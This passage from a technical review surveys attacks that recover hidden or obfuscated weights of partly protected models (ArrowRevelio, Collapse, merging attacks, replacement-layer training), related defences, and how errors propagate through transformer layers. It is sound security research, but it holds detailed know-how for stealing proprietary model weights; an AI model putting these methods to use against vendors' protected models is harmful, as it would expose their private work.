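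ArrowRevelio matched between 99.92% and 100% of the arrows in six combinations of model and task. The attack on BERT-base took about 12 seconds. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 99.54% of test inputs for BERT-base, 97.94% for GPT-2, and 94.39% for the vision model ViT-B/16. Fidelity figures like these are rare in work on hidden layers. The attack matched the two image generators' arrows at least as well as the classifiers', but the rebuilt generators' images differed noticeably in detail from the originals', perhaps because small weight errors compound over the many generation steps.

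The LWE argument also fails in practice. ArrowCloak's evidence for it included tests of whether the fine-tuning change looks like large enough Gaussian noise. Although all 73 protected layers of the BERT model passed those tests, ArrowRevelio still matched every arrow in them.

### What the attack keeps and what it fills in

ArrowRevelio recovers private information, not only the public model that it starts from. After matching, it fits two numbers per column, the scale $\hat p$ and the amount of mask. Writing out the fit, with $\hat u$ as the estimated mask direction of length one, gives the rebuilt column

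$$\hat w = \frac{(I - \hat u\hat u^\top)\,\bar w}{\hat p} + \hat u\hat u^\top w_{\text{public}}.$$

The first term comes from the disguised private column and covers every direction except the mask's. The second term fills in the mask's direction with the public model's value. BERT-base's columns have at least 768 dimensions, so replacing one direction loses very little of what fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning changed the column's length, some of that change is also lost, because the fit includes it in the secret scale.

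The formula also explains the effect of using more masks. When the defender uses $r$ masks, the public model supplies $r$ dimensions. As $r$ rose, the attack on BERT-base kept finding the right matches, but the rebuilt model became steadily less faithful to the original.

| Number of masks | Arrows matched | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% |
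| 256 | 100% | 74.43% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% |

The task has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than guessing. At 512 masks, however, the TEE does about as much arithmetic on the correction as it would on the protected multiplications, so there is no longer a reason to use the GPU. ArrowRevelio also uses no queries or training data. An attacker who had either could use the rebuilt model as a starting point for training, so the 48% figure is not an upper limit on what leaks.

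The attack depends heavily on having the right ancestor. With a GPT-2 pretrained independently by other people, it matched only 0.09% of the arrows, and accuracy fell to 51.83%. But the attacker can tell in advance whether a model is the true ancestor, because only then does the best match for each arrow stand out clearly. All the language models in these tests were small by current standards.

### Several disguises of the same weights

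Some systems change the secret key every few rounds so that an attacker cannot accumulate observations under one key. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the key can help the attacker by providing several obfuscated versions of the same private matrix.

They first express the weight transformations of seven published schemes in a common form,

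$$\widetilde W = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi.$$

Here $S$ is a sparse mask that alters a small share of the entries, $L$ is a mask confined to a few directions, $D$ rescales the columns and $\Pi$ reorders them. They then prove that any practical combination of these four operations can be rewritten in this general form. The proof is simple algebra, since two reorderings combine into one reordering, two sparse masks into one sparse mask, and so on. An attack on the general form therefore applies to every scheme built from these operations.

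Their attack, Collapse, compares disguises with each other before it uses a public model. The attacker takes $k$ columns from each of two disguises, each of which uses $r$ mask directions. If both sets hide the same private columns, the combined set has rank $k + 2r$. Each mismatched column raises the rank by one. The attacker can therefore work out which columns correspond, then find the mask directions and remove them. The attacker can't recover the part of the columns that lies along the masks from one pair of disguises, but another pair has different masks and supplies that part. ArrowRevelio has only one disguise, so it has to fill in the missing part from the public model.

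Collapse needs the public ancestor only later, to restore the columns' original order, estimate their lengths and replace entries that the sparse mask has altered. It finishes by training on at most 1% of the original task data. Collapse therefore assumes a stronger attacker than ArrowRevelio does, one who has at least four disguises and some labelled examples.

The tests covered five published schemes and the general form, on four models with up to 1.54 billion parameters. Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, the rebuilt models scored between 89.97% and 90.63%, depending on the scheme. An attacker given the private weights scored 91.11%, and one with only the ancestor and the same task data scored 62.51%. The attacker with only the ancestor also used the final training, so that training cannot account for much of the gap between its score and those of the rebuilt models. In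 a separate check on BERT-base, the calculated steps recovered the column order perfectly and the low-rank mask almost perfectly. Each accuracy figure comes from a single run, and the attack assumes the sparse mask stays the same when the other keys change.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise, which mixes several columns together and several rows together, so that no exposed column or row is a copy of a single private one. Collapse averaged 62.23% against this disguise, about what an attacker gets from the ancestor alone. But for the smaller of two Qwen models on a sentiment task, the attack reached 67%, compared with 51% without the disguised weights, so those weights may still leak some information.

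More importantly, they tested the new disguise only against an attack designed for the old ones, and they say they do not claim general security. ArrowCloak had also stopped the best attack of its day, but an attack designed for it succeeded about a year later. The speed advantage is also uncertain. In their prototype, one protected BERT-base block took about 900 milliseconds under either ArrowCloak or the new scheme, and the GPU spent only about 5 or 6 milliseconds of that computing. Data transfer and work inside the TEE took nearly all the rest. A better implementation would presumably reduce this overhead.

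### A bound that the public weights already satisfy

Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about disguised weights with a different method, and they give a theorem that bounds the attacker's error. They study model merging, in which someone averages several models fine-tuned from the same ancestor to get one model with all their skills. To prevent this, some publishers transform their weights before release so that the model computes the same function but cannot be merged with others. The transformations are the symmetries described earlier, invertible matrices in attention and reorderings of neurons in the feed-forward part.

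Let $W_0$ be a public attention matrix, $\tau$ the fine-tuning change and $P$ the secret invertible matrix. The publisher releases $W_p = (W_0 + \tau)P$. The attack looks for the matrix $T$ that brings the released weights as close as possible to the public ones, by minimizing $\lVert W_pT - W_0 \rVert$, and takes $W_pT$ as the recovered private matrix. The theorem then says that

$$\lVert W_pT - (W_0 + \tau) \rVert \le \lVert \tau \rVert.$$

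Since $\tau$ is tiny compared with the weights, Guo and colleagues regard this as proof that the defence fails.

An attacker can meet the bound without looking at the released weights. Copying the public matrix $W_0$ gives an error of exactly $\lVert\tau\rVert$. If $W_p$ is square and invertible, the attack does precisely this. The best choice is $T = W_p^{-1}W_0$, which fits perfectly, and the "recovered" matrix is

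$$W_pT = W_pW_p^{-1}W_0 = W_0.$$

Suppose a single public weight is 5, the private weight is 5.1 and the secret multiplier is 3, so the publisher releases 15.3. The attacker compares 15.3 with the public weight and estimates the multiplier as 3.06. Dividing 15.3 by 3.06 gives 5, so the attacker loses the 0.1 that fine-tuning added because the estimate of the multiplier includes it. Any other nonzero released value would also have given 5.

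The proof in the paper's supplement is consistent with this. It shows that the recovered matrix is $\Pi W_0$, where $\Pi$ now stands for the projection onto the space spanned by the columns of the fine-tuned matrix. Rearranging gives

$$\Pi W_0 = W_0 + (I - \Pi)\tau.$$

The attacker gets the public weights plus the part of the private change that lies outside the column space. If the matrix is square and invertible, its columns span the whole space, so the attacker recovers none of the private change. If it has many more rows than columns, the attacker can recover most of the change. The theorem is correct in both cases, but the number it bounds does not measure how much private information the attack recovers.

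The experiments are harder to interpret. On the vision model ViT-B/32, merging a protected model with others gave an average accuracy of about 5% on the protected model's task. After the attack, accuracy rose to 66.39%, close to the 67.23% for the same merge without protection. Public attention weights and correctly recovered feed-forward weights might explain much of that increase. But the attacked models on their own kept 88.80% accuracy, compared with 88.81% for the originals, which is a surprisingly small loss if every attention matrix had returned to its public value.

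One possible explanation is that fine-tuning the attention weights hardly mattered for these tasks. Another is that the software handled each attention head separately. A single head in this model has 768 rows and 64 columns, so the formula would keep about eleven twelfths of a randomly oriented change, measured by its squared size. But the paper describes one calculation for each projection matrix, which suggests that it used the full square matrices. Testing the model with the public attention weights and the recovered feed-forward weights would settle the question, but none of the paper's tables include that comparison.

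The result for the feed-forward part is sounder because the secret there is a reordering, which cannot absorb a fine-tuning change the way an arbitrary matrix can. An attacker who finds the correct order recovers the private weights exactly, including the fine-tuning changes. The second theorem guarantees this when $\lVert\tau\rVert$ is less than half the distance between the public matrix and its nearest reordered version. For 3,072 neurons with random weights of similar size, the condition holds for fine-tuning changes below roughly 1.8%. The measured changes of 0.1% to 1% satisfy it, but those near 1% do not do so by the overwhelming margin that Guo and colleagues claim. Two nearly identical neurons would break the guarantee, but confusing them would do little harm.

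Their proposed remedy pushes the attention weights away from the ancestor during fine-tuning, with a target distance of 5% of the public weights' size. On ViT-B/32, this cut the merged accuracy after the attack from 66% to 27%, while the protected model lost less than one percentage point on its own tasks. It would do little against attacks that match directions, because even a perpendicular change of 5% leaves a cosine of about 0.999 between the changed weights and the public ones.

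### What these calculations need

Each method requires something that a vendor might not expose.

| Calculation | What the attacker must see | Public model needed | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output matrix from logits | Full logit vectors for more prompts than the model's width | None | The width, and the matrix up to a linear map |
| Classifier on a known encoder | Class probabilities | The exact encoder | The private layer, or an approximation if the encoder was fine-tuned |
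| ArrowMatch | Reordered and rescaled weights, plus answers to queries | The ancestor | Column order, then a working copy |
| ArrowRevelio | One set of masked weights | The exact ancestor | Most of the private weights |
| Collapse | Several sets of masked weights, plus a little task data | The ancestor | A working copy close to the original |
| Merging attack | One set of transformed weights | The exact ancestor | Feed-forward weights; for square attention matrices, only the public values |

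The last four methods cannot be used on a layer sealed entirely inside a TEE, because it exposes no weights in any form. In a semi-open model, an attacker can use the ancestor's version of the layer instead. The attacker can estimate how close that version is by comparing the vendor's public layers with the ancestor's and assuming that fine-tuning changed the sealed layers by a similar amount. However, the ancestor's weights do not contain the change itself, which is the part that belongs to the vendor.

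The first two methods use outputs, which a semi-open model exposes. They work because only one linear step separates the unknown weights from something the attacker can see. A complete transformer layer contains a softmax and a nonlinear feed-forward function, so even an attacker who knows its exact inputs and outputs cannot solve for its weights with one system of linear equations. Researchers have calculated the weights of small ReLU networks layer by layer, but an attacker who wants to reproduce a sealed layer of a language model generally has to train a replacement.

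## Recovering layers by training a replacement

To train a replacement, the attacker sends many prompts to the semi-open model and records its outputs. The attacker then replaces the hidden layers with randomly initialized layers of the same design and trains them until the rebuilt model reproduces those outputs. This attack requires no linear shortcut or disguised copy of the weights. Huang and colleagues assume it throughout their work on the transition layer.

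### Three training targets

Let $g$ be the function that the hidden layers compute and $g_\phi$ the replacement, with weights $\phi$. Let $\theta$ stand for the public weights and $F$ for the whole rebuilt model. For each prompt $x$ with recorded answer $y$, the three forms of the attack minimize

$$\text{FT-all:}\quad \min_{\phi,\,\theta}\ \sum \ell\big(F(x;\phi,\theta),\,y\big)$$

$$\text{FT-closed:}\quad \min_{\phi}\ \sum \ell\big(F(x;\phi,\theta),\,y\big)$$

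$$\text{SEM:}\quad \min_{\phi}\ \sum \big\lVert g_\phi(x) - g(x)\big\rVert^2$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives a low probability to the recorded answer. "FT" stands for fine-tuning.

FT-all starts the public layers at their true values but trains them along with the replacement. They can then adapt to a faulty replacement, which may raise the rebuilt model's scores without bringing the replacement's weights any closer to the hidden ones. This training can also damage the public layers, because the replacement layers start out random and feed noise to the public layers above them. FT-closed keeps the public layers fixed, so the replacement must be trained to fit them.

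Both forms compute an error at the final output and pass it back through the model. In Llama2-7B, the error passes through 31 public layers if the first layer is hidden, but only through the output matrix and the final normalization if the last layer is hidden. SEM avoids this path by comparing the replacement's output directly with the hidden module's recorded output. It uses no public layers above the hidden module, but it needs the ones below, or the embedding table, to compute the module's input. Huang and colleagues took SEM from work by Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) on copying commercial embedding models, where the attacker sees only the returned vectors.

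The standard training set has 51,000 examples, half from practice questions for MMLU and half from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with machine-written answers. Huang and colleagues say the attack uses answers recorded from the victim model. But when they describe the training data, they explain only how they sampled and formatted the two collections, and they mention no step that replaces the original answers with the victim's. If they kept the original answers, FT-all and FT-closed trained the model to answer correctly, not to imitate the victim. That would help explain how a rebuilt model could beat the original on MMLU.

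### Why hidden bottom layers expose their output

A vendor can encrypt the vectors that leave the TEE, but the public layers cannot compute with encrypted numbers. *TBNet* (2024) points out that an attacker can exploit this weakness in DarkneTZ by observing the sealed layers' inputs and outputs and using them to train substitute layers.

Hidden bottom layers always expose their output, because the first public layer takes it as input, whereas top layers hidden together with the output matrix need not expose anything except text.

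SEM is therefore best suited to the arrangement Huang and colleagues recommend. Yet with the two bottom layers of Llama2-70B hidden, SEM scored no better than an attack on a fully hidden model. SEM does not use the long path back from the final output, so that path cannot explain the result.

### Counting the observations

A shortage of data is an obvious suspect, and a rough count can test it. One layer of Llama2-7B has four attention matrices of $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ and three feed-forward matrices of $4{,}096 \times 11{,}008$, which makes about 202 million parameters. The training inputs are at most 512 tokens long, and under SEM each token supplies 4,096 output values. The total is at most

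$$51{,}000 \times 512 \times 4{,}096 \approx 107 \text{ billion values},$$

or some 530 for every parameter.

The useful number is smaller because many Alpaca examples are far shorter than 512 tokens. At an average of 100 tokens, the ratio would drop to about 100. The values are also correlated, because the same words recur and tokens in one text share much of their context. Even so, the attacker seems to have far more observations than unknowns. For the two hidden layers of Llama2-70B, which together have about 1.7 billion parameters, the same calculation gives up to 125 values per parameter.

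FT-closed trains on much less information if the recorded answers are text. Choosing one token out of 32,000 conveys at most 15 bits, so 26 million tokens convey at most about 390 million bits, or two per parameter. Full logits would remove most of this disadvantage, since each logit vector contains up to 4,096 independent numbers.

For SEM, then, the obstacle is more likely to be the choice of inputs or the training itself. The examples have to exercise the layer in the same ways as the benchmarks, and general instructions and multiple-choice questions contain little of the code and mathematics that some benchmarks require. Huang and colleagues built larger sets of up to 500,000 examples, adding mathematics problems and conversations about medicine and programming, and found that these barely helped FT-all against Llama2-7B's hidden first layer. This makes poor coverage a less likely explanation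 for FT-all's results, but it could still explain SEM's.

### How far random weights can move

The training settings may explain part of FT-all's failure. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ for FT-all and FT-closed, following the Llama 2 report. That rate is meant for fine-tuning a model that already works, which takes only small adjustments, but a randomly initialized layer needs large ones.

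With batches of 128 examples and five passes through the data, the attack on Llama2-7B makes about 2,000 updates. The optimizer, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most, and the cosine schedule lowers that rate to about half its initial value on average if it ends near zero. If every update pushed a weight in the same direction, the weight would travel about

$$2{,}000 \times 10^{-5} = 0.02.$$

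If the pushes had random signs, the weight would end up only about 0.0005 from where it started. A typical entry in a random $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix is about 0.016 under Xavier initialization, which Huang and colleagues use when they measure recovery difficulty. So training could change the random values by as little as about 3% or replace them completely. The actual change is somewhere in between, and the rebuilt layer may well have kept much of its random start.

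Huang and colleagues report that the training loss stabilized on Llama2-70B, but a schedule that lowers the learning rate toward zero tends to flatten the loss whether or not the replacement layer has learned to reproduce the original. Their argument for recovery difficulty also assumes that training moves the parameters very little, since it treats the loss after the attack as the loss at the random start plus a small correction. If so, a low score may reflect training that moved the parameters too little as much as a layer that is hard to recover. The larger datasets allow more updates, but ten times as many updates with random signs would move a weight only about three times as far.

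The same settings did work when only the last layer was hidden. That layer may be easier to do without, because the residual stream carries the output of the lower layers past it. If so, training might achieve a lot just by stopping the random layer from disrupting that output.

SEM's weights could change far more during training. Its learning rate was $1.5\times10^{-4}$, and 30 passes in batches of 32 make about 48,000 updates. A weight could change by up to 3.6, more than 200 times its typical starting size, so a short training run is not a good explanation for SEM's failure.

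One remaining possibility is the loss function. Squared error gives the most weight to coordinates with large values, so a replacement could fit those well and still miss small ones that later layers depend on. Another is that the replacement fit well, but its remaining error grew through the later layers. Measuring the replacement's output error on new prompts, at the cut and again a few layers higher, would distinguish between the two.

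### Starting from a public ancestor

If the victim model was fine-tuned from a public base model, an attacker can start the replacement layers from the base model's weights instead of random ones. This applies to two of the models Huang and colleagues tested, Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-70B-chat, because Meta also published their base models. With the base model's bottom layers in place of the hidden ones, the rebuilt model would probably work fairly well before any training.

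*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tests a similar attacker against small image classifiers. The attacker takes a public pretrained network with the same architecture as the victim and copies the victim's exposed layers into it. The hidden layers keep their public values. The attacker then queries the victim and trains the combined network on the labels it returns, without access to probabilities. The number of queries is less than 1% of the size of the training set.

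| What the vendor hides | Rebuilt ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Average over 12 cases, relative to hiding everything |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15.41% | 1.00× |
| A random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 79.28% | 3.76× |
| The last layer (DarkneTZ) | 70.11% | 3.92× |
| The first four layers (Serdab) | 78.01% | 4.03× |
| Nothing | 81.63% | 4.28× |

CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Even when the model was fully hidden, the attacker started from the public network, so most of the gain in the other rows comes from the victim's exposed layers.

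Hiding the bottom layers gave no consistent advantage. In 7 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset, the rebuilt model was more accurate with the first four layers hidden than with the last layer hidden. But this doesn't directly test the claim about language models. The bottom layers of an image network mostly detect edges and textures, which help with almost any task, so a public copy is a good substitute. A final classification layer often has no public counterpart, because the public network sorts images into different categories.

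Zhang and colleagues found that how well two defences did in tests depended on whether the attacker started from a pretrained model. Their designers had shown that DarkneTZ and Magnitude, which hides the largest 1% of weights, resisted attackers without one, but both systems did badly against attackers who had one. Hiding more layers did not reliably fix this. A vendor hiding AlexNet's layers from the top down had to hide the whole network on two datasets, but only 39% of the computation on the other two, to make the attacker do no better than if every layer were hidden.

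Their alternative, TEESlice, fixes the split before training. The vendor exposes a public network, trains small private slices attached to it, and seals every slice. The exposed weights then contain nothing private, and the attacker's average accuracy fell to 1.23 times that of attacks on a fully hidden model. In *TEESlice*, an extended version of the study, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that attacks on the older designs were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as attacks on fully hidden models, compared with 4.57 times for models with no protection. They also applied TEESlice to language models through LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices.

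TEESlice suits a vendor whose secret is the fine-tuning, but it does not help if the pretrained model is itself secret, since there is then no public network to expose. In that case, Huang and colleagues' assumption that the attacker starts from random weights is more realistic, because the attacker has no public model to copy from.

### Starting from neighbouring layers

An attacker without an ancestor still has the public layers next to the gap. The closest evidence on how useful these layers are comes from work on continuing to train a model after some of its layers are lost. Layers can be lost when engineers divide a model into stages, each a block of consecutive layers, and run the stages on cheap rented machines that the provider may withdraw at any time.

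Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, propose a method called CheckFree that rebuilds a lost stage from the stages on either side. If $W_{i-1}$ and $W_{i+1}$ are the neighbours' weights, the new stage starts at

$$W_i = \frac{\omega_{i-1}W_{i-1} + \omega_{i+1}W_{i+1}}{\omega_{i-1}+\omega_{i+1}},$$

where each $\omega$ is the squared size of that stage's latest gradient. A large gradient suggests that a stage still has much to learn, so this rule gives more influence to the less settled neighbour. Training then continues, with a learning rate 10% higher for the rebuilt stage.

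They compared four starting points for the replacement stage on a 500-million-parameter model, with each middle stage having a 16% chance of failing per hour. Random weights did worst. Copying the previous stage was much better, a plain average of the two neighbours was better still, and the gradient-weighted average was best. Each stage is 4 of the model's 24 layers, so a failure removed a far larger share of the layers than the one or two that Huang and colleagues hide.

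The main comparison was with two standard precautions: saving regular copies of the model and having each machine duplicate part of its neighbour's work. The table gives the hours of training the same model needed to reach a fixed loss.

| Method | 5% failures per hour | 10% | 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved copies | 558 | 622 | 634 |
| Duplicated work | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| CheckFree | 368 | 406 | 563 |
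| CheckFree+ | 355 | 368 | 461 |

Rebuilding from neighbours was faster than both precautions at the two lower failure rates, but duplicating work was faster at the highest. The repairs also slightly reduced the model's quality. After 30,000 training steps at the 16% rate, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 17.59 on web text with CheckFree, compared with 16.07 without failures. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

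CheckFree cannot rebuild the first or last stage, or two adjacent stages lost together. An end stage has only one neighbour, and Blagoev and colleagues add that copying it causes a large drop in performance because the end stages, particularly the first, serve a different function from the rest. CheckFree+ addresses the end-stage problem by swapping the first two stages, and the last two, in half of the training batches, so that each learns to stand in for the other. A thief cannot use this method because it must be applied while the original model is being trained.

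This gives some independent support to the idea that bottom layers are harder to replace than middle ones. However, Blagoev and colleagues attribute this to the first layers being specialized, which need not involve an error growing as it passes through the model. The result also does not support a transition deep in the middle of the stack, since the method rebuilt middle stages generally.

Their theoretical argument is looser than the experiments. It bounds the harm from a failure in terms of

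$$\big\lVert \omega_1 f_{k+1} + \omega_2 f_{k-1} - f_k \big\rVert^2,$$

the distance between the lost layer's function $f_k$ and a weighted mix of its neighbours' functions. But the method averages weights, and because the layers are nonlinear, averaging their weights is not the same as averaging their outputs. Neurons in two neighbouring layers have no natural pairing, so the average may act partly as a weakened layer that lets the residual stream through with little change. That could be why it beat a straight copy.

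An attacker could use CheckFree's starting point but not the rest of its repair, which resumes the model's original training with all the original data and lets every stage adjust. CheckFree also does not try to restore the lost weights. It is closest to FT-all with a better starting point and much more training.

### Models split among several parties

In split learning, a customer keeps the bottom layers and the private text, and a server trains the layers above. Yao and Li, in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, tested an attack in which the server tries to recover the text. The server starts with the public pretrained version of the customer's layers and a random guess at the text. It then alternately adjusts the guessed text and its copy of the layers until together they produce the vectors the customer sent.

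The attack worked only on GPT-2 when the customer held a single transformer layer, and only in the first round of training, before the customer's layers had moved away from their public values. In later rounds it failed on GPT-2, OPT, Llama and Qwen models, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA. But this server has to guess the text and the layers at once, and a wrong text paired with wrong layers can produce the right vectors. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how well an attacker on a semi-open model would do, because that attacker already knows the prompts.

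When many strangers train and run one model together, each holding a piece made up of a few layers, a participant could leave and rejoin repeatedly until they had collected every piece. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes to prevent this by regularly changing the coordinates of the activations passed between pieces. Two participants holding adjacent pieces agree on a random invertible matrix $T$. One multiplies its outgoing weights by $T$, and the other multiplies its incoming weights by $T^{-1}$. The model still computes the same function, but pieces collected at different times no longer work together.

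One experiment measured the protection by treating every layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a separate piece and stitching together mismatched pieces. The stitched model's perplexity was above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that level from scratch. Having every layer's weights, but in the wrong coordinates, therefore saved the attacker at most 40% of the computation.

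Calculation can be vastly cheaper than this retraining. Suppose the attacker records the vectors at one boundary for the same input at both times. If the rows of $X$ and $X'$ are the earlier and later vectors, then

$$X' = X\,\hat T,$$

where $\hat T$ is the accumulated change of coordinates. The model's vectors have 2,048 numbers, so 2,048 independent rows determine $\hat T$ exactly, and the two pieces fit again. Long and colleagues acknowledge this attack and argue that a participant in a shared network could rarely arrange for identical inputs at both times. Without those paired vectors, training had to search for coordinates that a few thousand of them would have fixed, which is why the 60% figure measures the difficulty of the search better than it measures the amount of missing information.

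## How an error in one layer affects the layers after it

A trained replacement for a hidden layer never matches the original exactly. If the later layers enlarge the remaining error, even a close copy of a bottom layer could be useless, which might explain SEM's failure on Llama2-70B. If they shrink it, something else must explain the failure.

### A formula for the error

Let $x$ be the vector entering a layer and $F(x)$ everything that the layer adds to it, from attention and the feed-forward part together. The layer's output is $x + F(x)$. If an earlier mistake changes the input to $x + e$, the output changes by

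$$e + F(x+e) - F(x) \approx (I + J)\,e.$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of $F$ at $x$, which measure how fast each number in the layer's contribution changes with each number in its input. The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream, which carries the error past the layer unchanged, and $J$ represents how the error changes the layer's contribution. In a transformer, $x$ includes the vectors of all the tokens, so an error in one token's vector can also reach later tokens through attention.

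The approximation only works for small errors. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) uses the same formula for random noise added to a model's embeddings. *Chaos in reason* (2026) provides a check on it, using small disturbances of different sizes around one token's vector. In the middle layers, the resulting error grew as the initial size to the power of 0.993 ± 0.007, close to the power of 1 that exact proportionality would give.

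An attacker may have to rebuild several layers. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ be the mistake that the replacement for layer $\ell$ makes, meaning the difference between its output and what the true layer would have produced from the same input. If $S$ is the set of rebuilt layers in a model with $L$ layers, applying the first formula repeatedly gives

$$e_{\text{out}} \approx \sum_{\ell \in S} (I+J_L)(I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_{\ell+1})\,\varepsilon_\ell.$$

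Each rebuilt layer adds one term to the output error, which is the layer's own error after it passes through the true layers above. If the first two layers of a four-layer model are rebuilt, the output error is $(I+J_4)(I+J_3)(I+J_2)\varepsilon_1 + (I+J_4)(I+J_3)\varepsilon_2$. An error in the last layer reaches the output unchanged.

The terms are vectors, so they can cancel. If an attacker trains two replacements together, the second can learn to offset some of the first one's errors. Under FT-all, every layer contributes a term because the public layers change too.

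Benchmark scores show only the combined result, so they cannot distinguish a large mistake $\varepsilon_\ell$ from a small one that the layers above enlarge.

### Absolute and relative error

The residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it, so an error that stays the same size becomes a smaller part of the stream. The relative error is $\lVert e_\ell\rVert / \lVert x_\ell\rVert$, and a layer's gain is the factor by which it multiplies that ratio:

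$$g_\ell = \frac{\lVert e_{\ell+1}\rVert / \lVert x_{\ell+1}\rVert}{\lVert e_\ell\rVert / \lVert x_\ell\rVert}.$$

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains the stream's growth with a simple model. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$ after $L$ layers. If an error enters with the first layer's output at 1% of the stream's length and stays the same size, it is about 0.18% of the stream's length after 32 layers. The relative error's average gain is about 0.946 per layer, even though no layer has corrected the error.

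Relative error is usually the better measure, because the model normalizes the residual stream before each attention and feed-forward step and again before it computes the logits. Absolute error can grow while relative error shrinks, so a report that errors "grow with depth" is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind of error.

### What a constant gain would do

Suppose every layer of a 32-layer model has the same gain $g$, and the attacker's replacement for one layer introduces a 1% relative error. After $n$ more layers, the error is $g^n$ percent.

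| Gain per layer | Final error from the first layer (31 layers follow) | Final error from the 29th layer (3 layers follow) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 19% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.2% | 0.86% |

Whether errors in early layers matter more than errors in later ones depends on the gain per layer. At a gain of 1.1, an attacker who can tolerate a final error of 1% must rebuild the first layer to within 0.05% but the 29th only to within 0.75%. At a gain of 0.95, early errors matter less than later ones, and the same attacker could accept an error of almost 5% in the first layer.

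Real gains vary from layer to layer, and how much an error grows or shrinks overall depends only on the product of the gains in the layers after it. If the five layers after the first each had a gain of 1.5 and the remaining 26 had 0.95, a 1% error in the first layer would grow to 2% by the last layer, while the same error in the sixth would shrink to 0.26%. The first few layers would then be worth hiding, even though errors shrink in most of the model.

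Mathematicians describe this kind of growth with the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run growth rate of a small disturbance. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies it to language models. A steady growth factor of 1.1 per layer corresponds to an exponent of about 0.095. A model with a few dozen layers is too shallow for a long-run rate to describe it fully, so the exponent can fail to reflect a burst of growth in the first five layers.

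The calculation also fails for large errors. Two unrelated vectors of the same length differ by about 141% of that length, so relative error tends to level off near that value. For a 10% error with a gain of 1.1, the formula gives 192%, which means only that the rebuilt model's final vector is unrelated to the original's.

### Gain depends on the direction of the error

A layer can enlarge an error in one direction and erase an equally large error in another. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of three models, using 1,000 text samples, in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They multiplied these Jacobians to follow a disturbance from the first layer to the last.

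The effective rank of each product is 4,096 if the layers stretch all 4,096 directions equally and close to 1 if one direction dominates. It was 6.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.9 for Gemma 4 E4B. For OLMo 3 7B, it fell from about 326 before training to 42 after, so the concentration is mostly learned.

Errors can survive in every direction even when the effective rank is low, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe the Llama result as about seven directions surviving. If the layers enlarged one direction a thousandfold and passed the other 4,095 unchanged, the effective rank would be about 1.06, yet no error would shrink. An error in a random direction would typically have 1/64 of its length along the enlarged direction and would grow about 16 times.

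This could matter for SEM, because a replacement could have a low squared error and still be wrong in the few directions that later layers amplify. FT-closed penalizes those errors most, provided the training signal propagates back through all the layers.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi.

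To test whether the later layer was reacting to the earlier one, they scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down before the later layer received it. The opposition rose and fell roughly in proportion. They then examined the eigenvalues of a symmetrized version of $J$. The later layer multiplies an error along an eigenvector by $1+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the corresponding eigenvalue. For the strongest components of the earlier layer's contribution, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5, so the later layer cancels some components almost completely and enlarges others by about half.

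An attacker might benefit if a rebuilt layer's errors resemble the content that the next layer normally removes. But the symmetrized matrix shows only the next layer's effect along the error's original direction, and that layer can add new errors in other directions while cancelling the original one. A badly trained replacement may also make errors that look nothing like a real layer's output.

### What normalization does to an error

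Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by its length. Ignoring a learned scale for each coordinate, the normalized vector is $\sqrt d\,x/\lVert x\rVert$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{norm}(x)}{\partial x} = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right).$$

The bracket removes any part of the error that points along $x$. If a vector is 1% too long but points the right way, the layer computes exactly the right contribution. But the excess length stays in the stream, so when the layer adds a contribution in a different direction, the sum points slightly the wrong way. The layer receives errors in all other directions divided by the length of the stream, so a longer stream makes $J$ smaller.

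The placement of normalization strongly affects how an error in one layer changes the layers after it. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) explains that the original transformer used post-normalization, which computes $\mathrm{norm}(x + F(x))$ and so resets the length of the residual stream after each addition. Most current models use pre-normalization, $x + F(\mathrm{norm}(x))$, which lets the stream grow.

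Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that this growth makes the late layers of pre-norm models nearly useless. As the norm of the residual stream grows, $J$ shrinks and $I+J$ approaches the identity. An error therefore passes through such a layer almost unchanged, with a gain close to 1.

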